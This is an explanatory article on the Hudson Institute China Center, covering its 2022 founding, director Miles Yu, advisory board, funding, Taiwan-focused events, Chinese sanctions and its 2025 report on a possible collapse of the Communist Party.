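# The Hudson Institute China Center: founding, mandate and leadership under Miles Yu

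## How the center was founded and who runs it

The Hudson Institute China Center is part of Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization in Washington. It opened in May 2022 and works on the Chinese Communist Party and how the United States should respond to it. Miles Maochun Yu, a historian of wartime China, has directed it from the start. He advised Secretary of State Mike Pompeo on China policy during the first Trump administration. The center holds public events, produces a podcast and publishes commentary and reports. It is small, and fellows outside it write much of what Hudson publishes about China.

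The strategist Herman Kahn, best known for his writing on nuclear war, founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists its fields as defense, international relations, economics, energy, technology, culture and law. China became a specialty well before the center existed. From 2014 Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, ran a program on Chinese strategy at the institute. His 2015 book *The Hundred-Year Marathon* argued that Beijing has a secret plan to replace the United States as the leading world power. In the *Annual Report 2019* (2021), the institute's leaders contrasted their "critical perspective" with a Washington establishment that had "hailed China's economic rise."

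In December 2020 the Trump administration picked Pillsbury to chair the Defense Policy Board, an outside panel that advises the Pentagon. John Walters, then Hudson's chief operating officer, congratulated him in Hudson's *Statement on the Appointment of Michael Pillsbury to Defense Policy Board* and called him an expert on the threat "from the Communist Party in China." So Hudson was already locating the problem in the party, and not simply in a rising China, before Yu's center opened. Pillsbury has since moved to the Heritage Foundation, another conservative institute.

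Hudson's tie to Pompeo also predates the center. The institute gave him its Herman Kahn Award in October 2019, while he was still in office. A week after he left the State Department, Hudson announced in its newsletter, *Hudson in 5* (2021), that he had joined as a distinguished fellow.

### The launch and the mission statement

Taiwan News dated the center's launch to May 19, 2022. Hudson Institute announced that the center would craft policy responses to "keep America's strategic focus on China" and foster a dialogue, at home and abroad, "rooted in the values of freedom and democracy." Yu became director, and Pompeo became chair of the advisory board, made up of outside figures who advise the center and lend it standing but are not on its staff or Hudson's board of trustees.

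Pompeo publicly called "the Chinese communist model of governance" the central threat of the age. Walters, by then Hudson's president, said that "the greatest threat today originates from the Chinese Communist Party." Neither mentioned China's navy, trade practices or size. A government can hope to bargain over trade practices, but it has much less to negotiate about if it regards the other side's political system as the danger. Yu makes a similar argument about the party.

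The mission statement in Hudson Institute's *China Center 中国中心*, the center's page on the institute's website, reads more like a research program. It commits the center to studying the "ideological, structural, and long-term" forces behind China's strategic intent, its "sharp power" (influence through pressure and manipulation inside other countries), and its weaknesses and vulnerabilities. The announcement assumed that Washington should stay focused on China and aimed to keep it focused, while the web page promises to explain why the PRC acts as it does, a question that evidence could answer in more than one way. The research still has a practical purpose, since its "central goal" is to produce American responses to what Hudson calls the China challenge. The attention to weaknesses points toward the center's later interest in how CCP rule might end.

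According to an identical sentence in both texts, the center will gather experts, policymakers and national leaders to "solidify and extend the non-partisan national consensus" on China. That wording implies that a consensus already exists and that the center can speak for it.

Democrats and Republicans agreed on a good deal about China in these years. The newsletter that announced Pompeo's arrival at Hudson also summarized a column on President Biden's first week by Walter Russell Mead, another Hudson fellow. Mead judged Biden's early decisions on China remarkably assertive. The new administration had invited Taiwan's representative to the inauguration, promised to continue arms sales to the island and put off high-level talks with Beijing until it had consulted allies. In 2024 Yu hosted Israel Soong, then director for cyber policy on Biden's National Security Council, for a conversation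 about competition with China.

"Non-partisan" is a fair description of the broad agreement the center hopes to build on, but not of the people who decide what should follow from it. The center's director and the chair of its board had worked together in the same administration. Hudson Institute's *Wilson Shirley* describes a third colleague, who was a speechwriter for Pompeo at the State Department and later a media fellow with the center. A Democrat could accept that China is a serious rival and still reject Pompeo's view that its form of government is the main threat of the age.

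The launch also fits awkwardly with Hudson's rules. In *Institutional Integrity and Transparency*, a policy statement, Hudson declares that it takes no institutional positions on particular matters of public policy and that its experts may follow their research wherever it leads. Those rules protect individual fellows who disagree, but on the day the center opened, Hudson's president publicly named the threat it existed to counter. Hudson's ties to Republican administrations have also continued. In the opening letter of Hudson's *Annual Report 2025*, Walters and the chair of the trustees reported that several colleagues had taken posts in the State Department, the National Security Council and the Department of War after the change of administration.

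### Miles Yu

Yu comes from Anhui province in eastern China and grew up in Chongqing. He studied history at Nankai University, moved to the United States in 1985 to attend Swarthmore College, and completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994. He then joined the US Naval Academy, where he is a professor of East Asia and of military and naval history. He has kept that post while directing the center.

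Yu's scholarly reputation rests on his work on the Second World War. *OSS in China* (1997) covers the operations in China of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency that preceded the CIA. *The Dragon's War* (2006) covers Allied operations in China between 1937 and 1947. According to his Hudson Institute staff biography, *Miles Yu*, he has also been an editorial consultant to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, since 1996, and he wrote a weekly column, "Inside China", for the *Washington Times* from 2011 to 2016. He now writes another weekly column for the same newspaper.

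Yu's time at the State Department is the main reason for his prominence, but what he did there is harder to verify than his books. Hudson's staff biography says he advised Pompeo on all matters related to China, helped "overhaul" American policy and took part in deliberations between government agencies. Hudson has reason to describe its own director generously. *Miles Yu*, a profile on the website of the University of California, San Diego's 21st Century China Center, gives a similar account, saying he was Pompeo's senior China adviser and played "a key role in redirecting America's policy on China." Such profiles often rely on information from their subjects, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

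By the summer of 2020, newspapers in Washington and Hong Kong were describing Yu as a force behind Pompeo's China policy. These reports are better evidence because he was still in the job and had no center to promote. Yu described the approach to reporters as "principled realism" and stressed the difference between the Chinese people and the party that governs them. Beijing took him seriously enough to sanction him in December 2022, nearly two years after he left the State Department, although it made no specific accusation against him.

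Taken together, this is good evidence that Yu was Pompeo's principal in-house adviser on China and that people who followed the department thought he mattered. It does not show which speeches, sanctions or rules began with him. Advisers write memoranda for others to sign, and it is easy to claim credit for a policy change when many officials wanted it.

### A small staff

Hudson was still looking for a full-time program manager when it announced the center. In November 2024, an earlier version of Hudson Institute's *Miles Yu* listed Shane Leary as research associate and program manager. Colin Tessier-Kay followed him as research fellow and program manager and still held the post in August 2026. In November 2026, the center's experts page listed only Yu.

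The staff list in Hudson's 2024 annual report includes two people with China Center titles, Yu and Tessier-Kay. The Center on Europe and Eurasia has four, the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology has five, and the Japan Chair, Hudson's program on Japan, has seven. Two is a low number for a subject that Hudson's president called the greatest threat of the day.

One explanation is that Hudson spreads its work on China across the institute. In the same report, it credits its research on the Chinese economy to John Lee and Thomas Duesterberg, and on religious persecution and forced labor to Nina Shea and Olivia Enos. None of them has a China Center title, though several have spoken at its events. The fellows who write on artificial intelligence are also mostly outside the center. Readers who see "Hudson" in a headline about China may need to check which part of the institute is involved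 before attributing the view to Yu.

Yu's position may be part-time. Hudson has to name its best-paid employees in its annual tax returns, which ProPublica republishes on its page *Hudson Institute Inc*. The returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 list the directors of the defense and Middle East centers, at roughly $264,000 to $294,000 a year, but not Yu. His absence would fit a director who also has a professorship, though it proves only that Hudson paid him less than the other two directors.

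### The advisory board

By December 2022 the advisory board had three members: Pompeo, the former American diplomat Paula Dobriansky and Scott Morrison, who had been prime minister of Australia until that May. Dobriansky moderated panels at the center's events in 2023 and 2024, and Pompeo and Morrison spoke at its conference on Taiwan in May 2024.

It is unclear whether Pompeo still chairs the board. The center's page listed him as chair in December 2024, as did Hudson's annual report for that year. By July 2025, however, Hudson had changed his personal page to say that he "was a distinguished fellow." A year later, the page still had that wording and did not mention the board, and the most recent event on it was from September 2024.

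Pompeo could have kept the chair after giving up his fellowship, since a board member need not be a Hudson fellow. Morrison, for example, has no other title at Hudson. But the last firm evidence that Pompeo held the chair is two years old, and the launch announcement is not enough to establish that he is the current chair. Morrison's membership is more certain, because Hudson Institute's *Scott Morrison* still identified him as a member in July 2026. Dobriansky's present status is as uncertain as Pompeo's.

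Morrison's appointment caused the one public dispute about how the center is run. When he joined in late 2022, he was no longer prime minister but still represented the seat of Cook in Australia's parliament. Australian newspapers objected to a sitting legislator taking a role at an American think tank, and the *Sydney Morning Herald* pointed out that the media owner Rupert Murdoch gave Hudson $100,000 a year. Responsible Statecraft's *DC think tank puts hawkish former Aussie PM on China Center board* then raised a legitimate legal question. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained American foreign policy and opposes much of what Hudson recommends.

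It concerned the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which applies to anyone who engages in political activity in the United States at the request, or under the direction or control, of a "foreign principal." Such an agent must register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, the activities and the money involved. Here Morrison would have been the foreign principal and Hudson his agent. The center plainly tries to influence American policy, as its mission statement shows, so the issue was whether a seat on the advisory board gave Morrison any control over the center's activities.

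David Laufman, a lawyer who once oversaw FARA enforcement at the Justice Department, told the magazine that a seat on the board of a think tank program "connotes a measure of direction and control," and that in his old job he would have looked into what Morrison did there. He said Australia's interest in keeping the United States engaged in Asia as a counterweight to China made it more likely that Morrison would use the position to press for views that served Australian security. But Joshua Ian Rosenstein, a lawyer in private practice who specializes in FARA, said a foreign politician on an advisory board would not necessarily trigger registration. He still recommended that the role be honorary or purely advisory and that Hudson's officers be free to ignore the advice. He also said it might be wise for the adviser to make no specific recommendations about programs.

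Laufman and Rosenstein disagreed less than the headline suggested. Neither lawyer settled whether Hudson had to register. Both thought the answer depended on Morrison's duties, which only Hudson or Morrison could describe. Hudson and Morrison did not answer the magazine's repeated requests for comment.

The evidence that Morrison directed anything is thin. The magazine relied mainly on a public conversation between Morrison and Yu on December 6, 2022, in which Morrison praised the alliance between Australia, the United States and Britain and warned that China wanted to change global rules to suit itself. Yu and Pompeo had held such views for years and needed no instruction from Australia. Laufman's concern about a serving foreign official also became much weaker when Morrison left parliament in early 2024, although the act covers private foreign citizens too. Hudson could have ended the argument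 in 2022 by describing in one paragraph what its advisory board does.

### Funding

Hudson solicits donations for the China Center on the center's page but publishes no separate budget for it. The figures it releases cover the whole institute. Hudson's annual report for 2024 lists revenue of $32.9 million and expenses of $26.7 million, with 64 percent of the spending categorized as national security. The tax return for the same year, as reproduced by ProPublica, lists similar expenses, $26.4 million, but revenue of only $22.7 million. Most of the gap probably comes from investments. The annual report attributes 44 percent of revenue to "investment activity," or about $14 million, while the tax return lists less than $5 million from investment income and sales of assets. Tax returns leave out gains on investments that an organization still holds.

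Some donors earmark their gifts for particular parts of Hudson. Grantable's *Hudson Institute Inc*, a database of grants from foundations' tax filings, shows that in 2024 the Sarah Scaife Foundation gave $135,000 for the Center on Europe and Eurasia, $115,000 for the Center for Religious Freedom and $100,000 for a defense program. None of the thirty most recent grants in the database mentions the China Center. This is weak evidence about who funds the center, because the database covers grantmaking organizations and would miss direct gifts from individuals and companies, which together provided 39 percent of Hudson's revenue in 2024.

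Hudson's policy bars contributions from non-democratic governments and anyone acting on their behalf, which rules out money from Beijing. It allows money from democratic governments, and the donors in the 2024 report include Japan's foreign ministry, the Estonian embassy and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, Taiwan's de facto embassy. U.S. military contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Palantir, also donated. The Taiwanese contribution is the most relevant to Yu's center because Taiwan's defense is one of the center's most frequent subjects, but Hudson does not disclose which programs the money supported.

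## Events, the podcast and the work on Taiwan

Taiwan is the most common subject of the center's public events. Yu's Hudson staff page lists 32 events featuring him between the center's launch in May 2022 and July 24, 2026, nine of them about Taiwan. Older versions of the center's event list add six without him, three in September 2022 and three in the summer of 2024, for a total of 38. The table sorts them by main subject, based on their titles and descriptions.

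| Main subject | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 9 | China's Anti-Secession Law; the 2024 election |
| Alliances and China's activity in other regions | 8 | The AUKUS defense pact; Latin America; the Arctic |
| Human rights and repression | 5 | Hong Kong's security law; Falun Gong |
| Economy | 5 | Supply chains; American companies in China |
| Technology | 3 | Telecommunications; cyber policy |
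| War and deterrence | 3 | China's preparations for war |
| China's political system | 2 | A post-communist China |
| Other | 3 | Influence operations; fentanyl; a training course |

The total is approximate. The older lists cover only May to December 2022 and July 2023 to September 2024, so the count probably misses some events that Yu did not take part in. It also includes Hudson events at which he was a guest, such as the November 2023 launch of a center on North America, which appears on his page but not on the China Center's list.

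Yu's own appearances are a steadier measure, and they have become less frequent: 14 in 2023, nine in 2024, four in 2025 and three in the first seven months of 2026. Taiwan took up more of the program over the same years, as the subject of one event in 2023, five of the nine in 2024 and three of the seven since. The 2024 increase was partly because Taiwan elected a new president that January and the Taiwan Relations Act, which governs American ties with the island, turned 45 in April.

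All four members of Congress on the lists are Republicans: Senators Dan Sullivan, Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn, and Mike Waltz, then a representative, who moderated a panel on Chinese influence operations. Biden's cyber policy director also came, but the center has found it easier to draw Republican speakers, despite its talk of a non-partisan consensus.

### The podcast and the training course

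Yu's most regular output is *China Insider*, a podcast he hosts, which Hudson Institute still described as weekly in November 2026. Hudson promises his commentary and news that "mainstream American outlets often miss."

According to Hudson Institute's summary of an August 2025 episode, Yu began with the state of China's social welfare system. He then discussed a collision between two Chinese vessels near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim, and explained how it fitted China's "gray-zone" operations, meaning pressure that stops short of open war. The last topic, close to his field as a historian, was the party's plans to celebrate the eightieth anniversary of victory in the Second World War. Yu weighed the anti-Japanese feeling rising around the anniversary against the popular protests then under way in China. The podcast is a better guide to his own opinions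 than the center's panels, where he often only moderates.

The center's page also has a "Stay Informed" heading, apparently for an email newsletter. In June 2023, Yu was one of five speakers at "The China Threat", a three-day certificate course that Hudson's Political Studies program ran for early- and mid-career professionals.

### The Anti-Secession Law conference

The center's most ambitious event on Taiwan was a day-long conference in May 2024 on China's Anti-Secession Law, which the country's legislature passed in March 2005. Much of the law concerns peaceful unification and encourages trade, travel and negotiation across the Taiwan Strait. But Article 8 commits the state to "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession under any name, if major incidents occur that would entail secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted.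 China's cabinet and its top military body decide when to act and report to the legislature's standing committee.

The third condition is the broadest because Beijing could consider it met by concluding that talks had failed, even if Taiwan had done nothing.

The center and Robert Tsao, who founded the Taiwanese chipmaker United Microelectronics Corporation, hosted a conference on China's Anti-Secession Law on May 15, 2024, five days before Taiwan's new president, Lai Ching-te, took office. The organizers called the law a grave threat to global stability and to Taiwan's right to self-determination in their announcement, *The Pernicious Impact of China’s Anti-Secession Law* (Hudson Institute, 2024).

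Walters and Pompeo opened the day. Cotton and Blackburn then joined Tsao to discuss the law's effect on Taiwan and regional peace. Three law professors examined its legal basis: Yu-Jie Chen of Taiwan's Academia Sinica, Margaret Lewis of Seton Hall University and Donald Clarke of George Washington University. After a conversation between Yu and Morrison, a final panel discussed countermeasures. The panelists were Heino Klinck, a former Pentagon official responsible for East Asia; Vincent Chao, former head of the political division at Taiwan's office in Washington; and Bonny Lin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

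Blackburn criticized the law most bluntly. She called it "nothing more than a pretext" for an armed invasion and said that the party's whims, not laws, rule China (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Senator Blackburn Reaffirms Taiwan is a Country at Hudson Institute*, 2024). She also promoted her Taiwan Democracy Defense Lend-Lease Act, a bill to strengthen the island's defenses.

Her argument raises the question of why the conference spent a day on the law. If the party does as it likes whatever the law says, the law restrains nobody, and Taiwan would be no safer without it. CSIS offered one answer in *The PRC’s Anti-Secession Lawfare and its Implications* (2024), its announcement of a later forum. It said Beijing has used the law to justify coercion and to discourage other governments from closer ties with Taiwan. On that view, the law is aimed mainly at audiences abroad, so explaining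 it to them is a sensible response.

According to a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), Clarke also thinks the law has had very little effect on litigation inside China. He knew of one case in which Chinese courts had cited it to fine a Chinese company, which could become a precedent. The report places more emphasis on the law as a foundation for further rules.

In a speech in Taipei a few days after the conference, Pompeo dismissed the law and Beijing's talk of "reunification" as "propaganda" and urged Washington to recognize Taiwan as a sovereign country, Huang and Chin reported in *Time has come for US to ‘recognize Taiwan’*. In their paraphrase, he attributed the law to Xi Jinping, though it predates Xi's leadership by seven years. His view is hard to reconcile with Blackburn's. If the law is only propaganda, recognition carries little extra risk, but if Beijing wants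 a pretext for invasion, it could cite American recognition under Article 8. Anyone who takes the law as seriously as the conference announcement did has to explain how the United States would deter Beijing's response to recognition.

Beijing soon built on the law with guidelines, drawn up in May 2024 and announced in June, that set out criminal punishments for what it calls "die-hard" advocates of Taiwanese independence. According to the CSIS report, the 22 articles cover minor steps toward independence as well as major ones. Lai's inauguration is a much likelier cause of the guidelines than a conference in Washington, but they supported the organizers' claim that an old statute still mattered.

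Tsao then took the subject to CSIS, which held a forum on the law in Taipei that August with the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank. The Prospect Foundation's *中國反分裂國家法與法律戰之影響* (2024) lists opening remarks by Tsao and by Taiwan's minister for mainland affairs, with Lin as a moderator and Chen as a speaker. Both women had been at the Hudson conference. The forum led to *Employing "Non-Peaceful" Means Against Taiwan*, a report by Lin and I-Chung Lai of the Prospect Foundation. Forum participants judged the law and the guidelines repressive compared with how other countries handle secession. CSIS disclosed that Tsao paid for the report. Hudson's announcement named him as a host but did not mention who paid for the conference.

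In September 2024, the center held an event on Taiwan's place in international bodies with the Taiwan United Nations Alliance and the *Washington Times*, which now carries Yu's column. Taiwan News reported that Pompeo called Beijing's claim to Taiwan a falsehood and said he was the only senior American official in nearly half a century to urge restoring diplomatic relations.

### The panels of July 2026

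By 2026 the center had shifted its focus from the legal case for an attack on Taiwan to what China does inside Taiwan without attacking. The change began in September 2025 with a Hudson Institute panel, *Hybrid Warfare and CCP Infiltration*, that included KJ Hsu, a judge at the Taipei District Court, and Sang Pu, president of the Taiwan Hong Kong Association.

Hsu, who hears national security cases at the court, returned on July 10, 2026. The center's announcement, *Taiwan's Institutional Defense* (Hudson Institute, 2026), listed the topics as technology theft, election influence, proxy networks and "gray-zone legal warfare." It argued that influence operations can wear down a democracy before anyone commits a prosecutable offense. It also said that Taiwan has faced these methods first and serves as "an early warning system for the democratic world."

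A judge who hears such cases is well placed to explain where Taiwanese law falls short. According to the announcement, the same methods also increasingly threaten US national security, but Taiwanese cases are weaker evidence for that. Taiwan shares a language with China, does a great deal of business there and faces a government that claims its territory, so some methods that work in Taiwan may work poorly in the United States.

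Two weeks later Yu hosted an online discussion, Hudson Institute's *Taiwan’s National Mobilization Against the China Threat* (2026). The guests were Chi-Chang Tsai, Pao-Yang Shen and Ting-Yu Wang, all legislators from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). Nobody from the Kuomintang, the main opposition party in Taiwan's divided legislature, took part.

Shen, better known as Puma Shen, connects the panel to the 2024 conference. He is a criminologist who studies Chinese influence operations, and Beijing has sanctioned him and called him a "diehard" separatist, the label it used in the guidelines based on the Anti-Secession Law. He ran for mayor of Taipei in the 2026 local elections. Stanford University quoted the scholar Pei-Chia Lan as saying that Shen campaigned on city policy and "did not talk about China-related issues at all."

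### Beijing's criticism and sanctions

Chinese officials and state media attacked the center within weeks of its launch. On June 27, 2022, the state-run Global Times cited unnamed sources to claim that the center existed to "concoct and disseminate anti-China rhetoric" (*Hudson Institute’s “China Center,” with Pompeo as its “distinguished fellow,” aims to*, 2022). It also cited "media reports" to claim that Hudson had taken sponsorship from Taiwan's authorities.

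A Shenzhen TV reporter asked about the center at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing the next day. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on June 28, 2022* (2022), Zhao replied that Hudson had "received long-term funding from the Taiwan authorities" and helped them spread "Taiwan independence" rhetoric. He said academic institutions should be bridges between countries and warned people to watch the center's "real purpose." Global Times' report on the briefing, *Academic institutes should be bridges rather than platforms for anti-China lies* (2022), added that Yu and Pompeo had visited Taiwan that March and met its president, Tsai Ing-wen.

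Zhao's charge about money has some support, because Hudson lists Taiwan's de facto embassy among its donors for 2024. But he gave no amounts or dates and no evidence that the money had bought anyone's opinion. He was also speaking of the whole institute, since the center was only a month old.

The first sanctions came on December 23, 2022. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented them as retaliation for American sanctions on two Chinese officials over human rights in Tibet (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 23, 2022*, 2022). It named Yu and Todd Stein, a congressional staff member, and said both had "long acted egregiously" on Tibet and other matters. DW reported that China would freeze any assets the two men had in the country, forbid Chinese people and organizations to deal with them, and bar them and their families from entry. The ministry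 identified Yu as Pompeo's former adviser and did not mention the center. Yu called the sanctions "a badge of honor" in the *Wall Street Journal*.

China sanctioned Hudson the following spring, after it gave Tsai an award during her trip through the United States. In its *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against Hudson Institute, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library* (2023), a decree of April 7, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused both institutions of providing a platform for "separatist activities." It prohibited every university, organization and individual in China from exchanges or cooperation with them. It also froze the Chinese assets of Walters and of Sarah May Stern, who chaired Hudson's trustees, and barred them from the country. Chinese internet users meanwhile spread a claim that Tsai had paid Hudson for the award, which CSIS's *Analyzing China’s Escalation after Taiwan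 President Tsai Ing-wen’s 2023 U.S. Transit* (2023) identified as false.

The decree named no particular assets, so the financial cost is hard to judge. The ban on exchanges more clearly hurts people who study China. Yu cannot visit the country, and no scholar at a Chinese university can lawfully join one of his panels. The center therefore has to rely more on exiles, foreign specialists and published material.

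Hudson's fullest reply was "Sanctioned Voices", an event the center held on December 11, 2024, with the National Security Institute and the International Republican Institute (IRI), an American organization that promotes democracy abroad. Yu welcomed the audience. IRI's president, Daniel Twining, who is himself under Chinese sanctions, said Beijing wanted to "silence, intimidate, and censor voices abroad," according to IRI's *Dr. Daniel Twining Addresses China’s Global Repression*. He described the sanctions on prominent Americans as a strategic mistake and part of a decision by Xi to decouple from the United States. In a recorded message, Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, said Beijing had increased its pressure on Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kongers and journalists living abroad.

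The speakers faced different risks. A senator or think tank president who loses access to China loses little and may gain standing in Washington. Frances Hui, a Hong Kong activist, and Elfidar Iltebir, a Uyghur American, spoke for communities whose members may still have relatives within the party's reach. Beijing's sanctions have not kept Hudson away from Taiwan, and the center held eight of its nine events on Taiwan after the sanctions decree of April 2023.

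## The argument about the Communist Party and the 2025 report on its collapse

Yu believes that Marxist-Leninist ideology drives the Chinese Communist Party, that the party's interests differ from those of the people it rules, and that its private promises are therefore worth little. He made this case inside the State Department and has repeated it in columns and on his podcast. In July 2025 he edited a report on what the United States should do if the party fell.

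### Why Yu distrusts the party's promises

Yu bases his argument on China's political system. In a September column for the *Washington Times*, Yu (2025) called China "a communist dictatorship with global ambitions" and wrote that its system makes coexistence "not difficult but impossible." If he is right, a tariff deal may settle one dispute but cannot end the rivalry. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, he has also argued that an insecure Communist Party sees the United States as a threat because of what America is. If so, American reassurance would achieve little.

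Yu's second claim is that the party is distinct from the people. In Independent Women's *Chinese Protestors Risking Their Lives* (2022), an interview about that winter's protests against COVID lockdowns, he said the lockdowns had only provided the opportunity for the protests and that the cause was "much more fundamental, much more ideological." On that reading, the protesters were rejecting a system of government as well as a health policy, and Washington could oppose Beijing while supporting ordinary Chinese people.

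Yu does not always distinguish between the two. In *Chinese Students in US Academia, Xi's Message to Zelenskyy*, a September 2025 podcast episode with Tessier-Kay, he said the large number of Chinese students in the United States was "very dangerous in the long run" because nearly 90 percent go home and strengthen the government there. He wanted to bar them from sensitive fields and make each one pledge to have no connection with Beijing. He blamed the party, which he said watches students through its consulates. But his proposals would also apply to students who favor democracy, who he said are afraid to hold events with Hudson.

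Yu's *The Dangerous Delusion of Quiet Diplomacy with China* (2026), which Hudson published in September, discusses the conclusion about promises. Yu writes that for more than half a century, advisers have told American statesmen to avoid embarrassing Beijing, let its leaders save face and trust what they say in private. He thinks few doctrines have produced "so much credulity with so little to show for it."

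Yu applies this idea to Ukraine. He said on the podcast that China gave Ukraine a security assurance in 1994 and later signed at least three partnership agreements with it, but took Russia's side after the 2022 invasion. He concluded that "China cannot be trusted." Those commitments were public, however, so the example does not show that private ones are worse. Yu's argument is strongest against promises that nobody can verify, because distrust does not rule out agreements that can be checked. The United States negotiated arms control treaties with the Soviet Union, another Marxist-Leninist state, and relied on inspections to confirm that it complied.

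### The argument in American policy

In the Hoover Institution's *Inside Trump's China Policy* (2026), an interview with the China scholar Elizabeth Economy, Yu described how he helped shift the first Trump administration from transactional engagement to a focus on the ideological differences between the American and Chinese systems. The change was most visible in 2020. In a speech at the Nixon Library that July, Pompeo replaced Ronald Reagan's motto "trust but verify" with "distrust and verify" and said the Chinese people were completely distinct from the party.

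The harsher tone also had a more immediate cause in the pandemic. David Stilwell, who had been the State Department's top official for East Asia, recalled in Senate testimony that Beijing tried to shift the blame for it, and that the department realized "bland, anodyne official statements" would not work and it needed a "more muscular" public diplomacy (Stilwell 2023). Yu's ideas gave officials an explanation of Beijing's behavior when they already wanted to respond more forcefully.

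Trump has been less receptive in his second term. He accepted Xi Jinping's invitation to Beijing, hoping to settle problems such as fentanyl, rare earths and tariffs. In *Diplomacy as Theater*, Yu warned that the party had long used such meetings as a tactic. As Trump set off in May 2026, Yu (2026) objected again in *Trump Should Reject China's Phony Demand for Mutual Respect* that Beijing uses diplomacy to mask coercion.

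### Nationalism, interest and rivalry

Many scholars think Yu has misidentified the cause of China's behavior. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China is "a status quo power with limited global aims." They want Washington to emphasize military deterrence less because they think it could create a confrontation "where none need exist." If they are right, a policy based on Yu's view could help produce the hostility he predicts. The American Spectator's *Foreign Affairs Features a Recipe for Defeat in Cold War II* quotes their argument in order to attack it.

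Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution, who handled China on Biden's National Security Council, takes Xi's politics more seriously but explains them differently. According to *Grading Their Own Wreck*, Domino Theory's critical review of his work, Czin sees Xi as leading a "counterreformation" to try to cure problems created by China's success, rather than as a second Mao.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer offers the alternative view that most challenges Yu's argument. He agrees that a powerful China is dangerous, but expects any rising great power to try to dominate its region, whether or not it is a democracy. If he is right, the rivalry would continue even if the party fell.

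China's territorial claims fit nationalism and rivalry better than Marxism. Chiang Kai-shek's non-Marxist Nationalist government, which the Communists overthrew, also claimed Taiwan, and in 1947 it published the map on which Beijing bases its claims in the South China Sea. In October 2025, Yu called Beijing's talk of reunification "a hoax sustained by fear, ideology and deception" and pointed out that Taiwan was never part of Communist China. The Washington Times (2025) reported that *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, published an unusually long rejoinder. But Yu's point concerns whether the claim is valid and does not explain why Beijing makes it.

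Ideology better explains what the party does at home. Most economists think China needs more household consumption, yet Xi has resisted it and tightened political control over business. A government interested only in growth would probably not do that. This supports Yu's description of the party, but not his much larger claim that coexistence is impossible.

Yu found academic support for the larger claim in Chenggang Xu, a Stanford scholar who joined him for Hudson Institute's *Understanding China's Political and Institutional Foundations* (2025). Xu argues that China has a "regionally administered" form of totalitarianism and that such systems are inherently expansionist. His argument depends on how the party organizes power, so it could hold even if officials did not believe the party's ideology. This is useful to Yu because the first chapter of his own 2025 report states that most party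 members "never really believed in Marxism-Leninism anyway."

### What *China after Communism* proposes

In *China after Communism*, the report he edited for the center, Yu (2025) wrote that a sudden collapse of the regime is "not entirely unthinkable." He called the project "an exercise in possibilities" and said it would examine the first steps after a collapse and China's longer-term path. The report has nine chapters, five by named contributors and four by anonymous ones. Yu let contributors choose whether to use their names, and some withheld them for professional, personal or security reasons. Shea is the only named chapter author on Hudson's staff.

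| Subject | Author | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| US special operations forces | Anonymous | Send small teams to support a provisional government |
| Biological research facilities | Ryan Clarke | Disable what he regards as a weapons program |
| Banks and debt | Ryan Clarke | Recapitalize, privatize and break up the banking system |
| Chinese assets in America | Gordon G. Chang | Freeze them if chaos or an unfriendly government follows |
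| Army, armed police and militia | Rick Fisher | Keep a smaller force and disband units tied to repression |
| Security and intelligence services | Anonymous | Learn from how European states dismantled their secret police |
| Minority regions | Nina Shea | Prevent ethnic violence and protect minorities |
| Past abuses | Anonymous | Set up a truth commission on South Africa's model |
| A new constitution | Anonymous | Call a convention to found a constitutional democracy |

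The center presented the report at a conference on July 16, 2025 (Hudson Institute, *After the Fall*, 2025). On one panel, Chang and Fisher discussed security with Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official. On the other, Shea discussed ethnic grievances and democratization with Piero Tozzi of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, William Nee of the National Endowment for Democracy and the law professor Donald Clarke. Yu moderated both panels, whose titles, "After Collapse" and "Disintegration," presupposed the party's fall.

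Ryan Clarke, a biosecurity specialist, wrote the chapter on finance. He wants the United States to put new capital into China's main banks and protect ordinary depositors. In return, each bank would give American authorities the account records of every party member, and those accounts would stay frozen during investigations. Chinese institutions would restructure bad assets and sell them, as he says the Bank of Japan did after the Second World War, and many small banks would replace the large ones. The new government would also repudiate debts it considered illegitimate and privatize state property.

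Clarke does not estimate the cost of the rescue. He estimates that Chinese banks hold $45 trillion in assets and that at least a third of their loans are bad, which implies about $15 trillion in troubled assets, or roughly half of annual US economic output. Some of the money would be recoverable, but Congress would still have to approve an enormous commitment to a country in upheaval.

Fisher counts 4.59 million full-time personnel in the army, the armed police and the Ministry of Public Security, plus 8 million part-time militia. He proposes a smaller army that would defend the country and respond to disasters, and could eventually join peacekeeping missions. The report's summary does not explain how a weak new government would persuade millions of armed people to demobilize.

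The chapter on biological facilities rests on Clarke's claim that China runs a large offensive program, which Beijing denies. He wants the United States to destroy the facilities rather than reform them. The anonymous chapter on the security services considers what would happen if the Ministry of State Security and local police bureaus broke apart, and recommends opening their archives to the public.

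The last chapter discusses the new constitution, including whether to redraw regional boundaries, how to handle relations with Taiwan and what to call the country. The chapter's author is anonymous, so readers cannot judge whether they have any experience of constitutional law.

### Critics from opposite directions

Shea's chapter on minority regions drew opposing criticisms. Arnaud Bertrand, an entrepreneur and commentator on China, thinks the report proposes using separatist movements to break up China. Ranade (2025), in *US think-tank envisions a non-communist China, but not independent Tibet*, complains that the report offers those movements too little.

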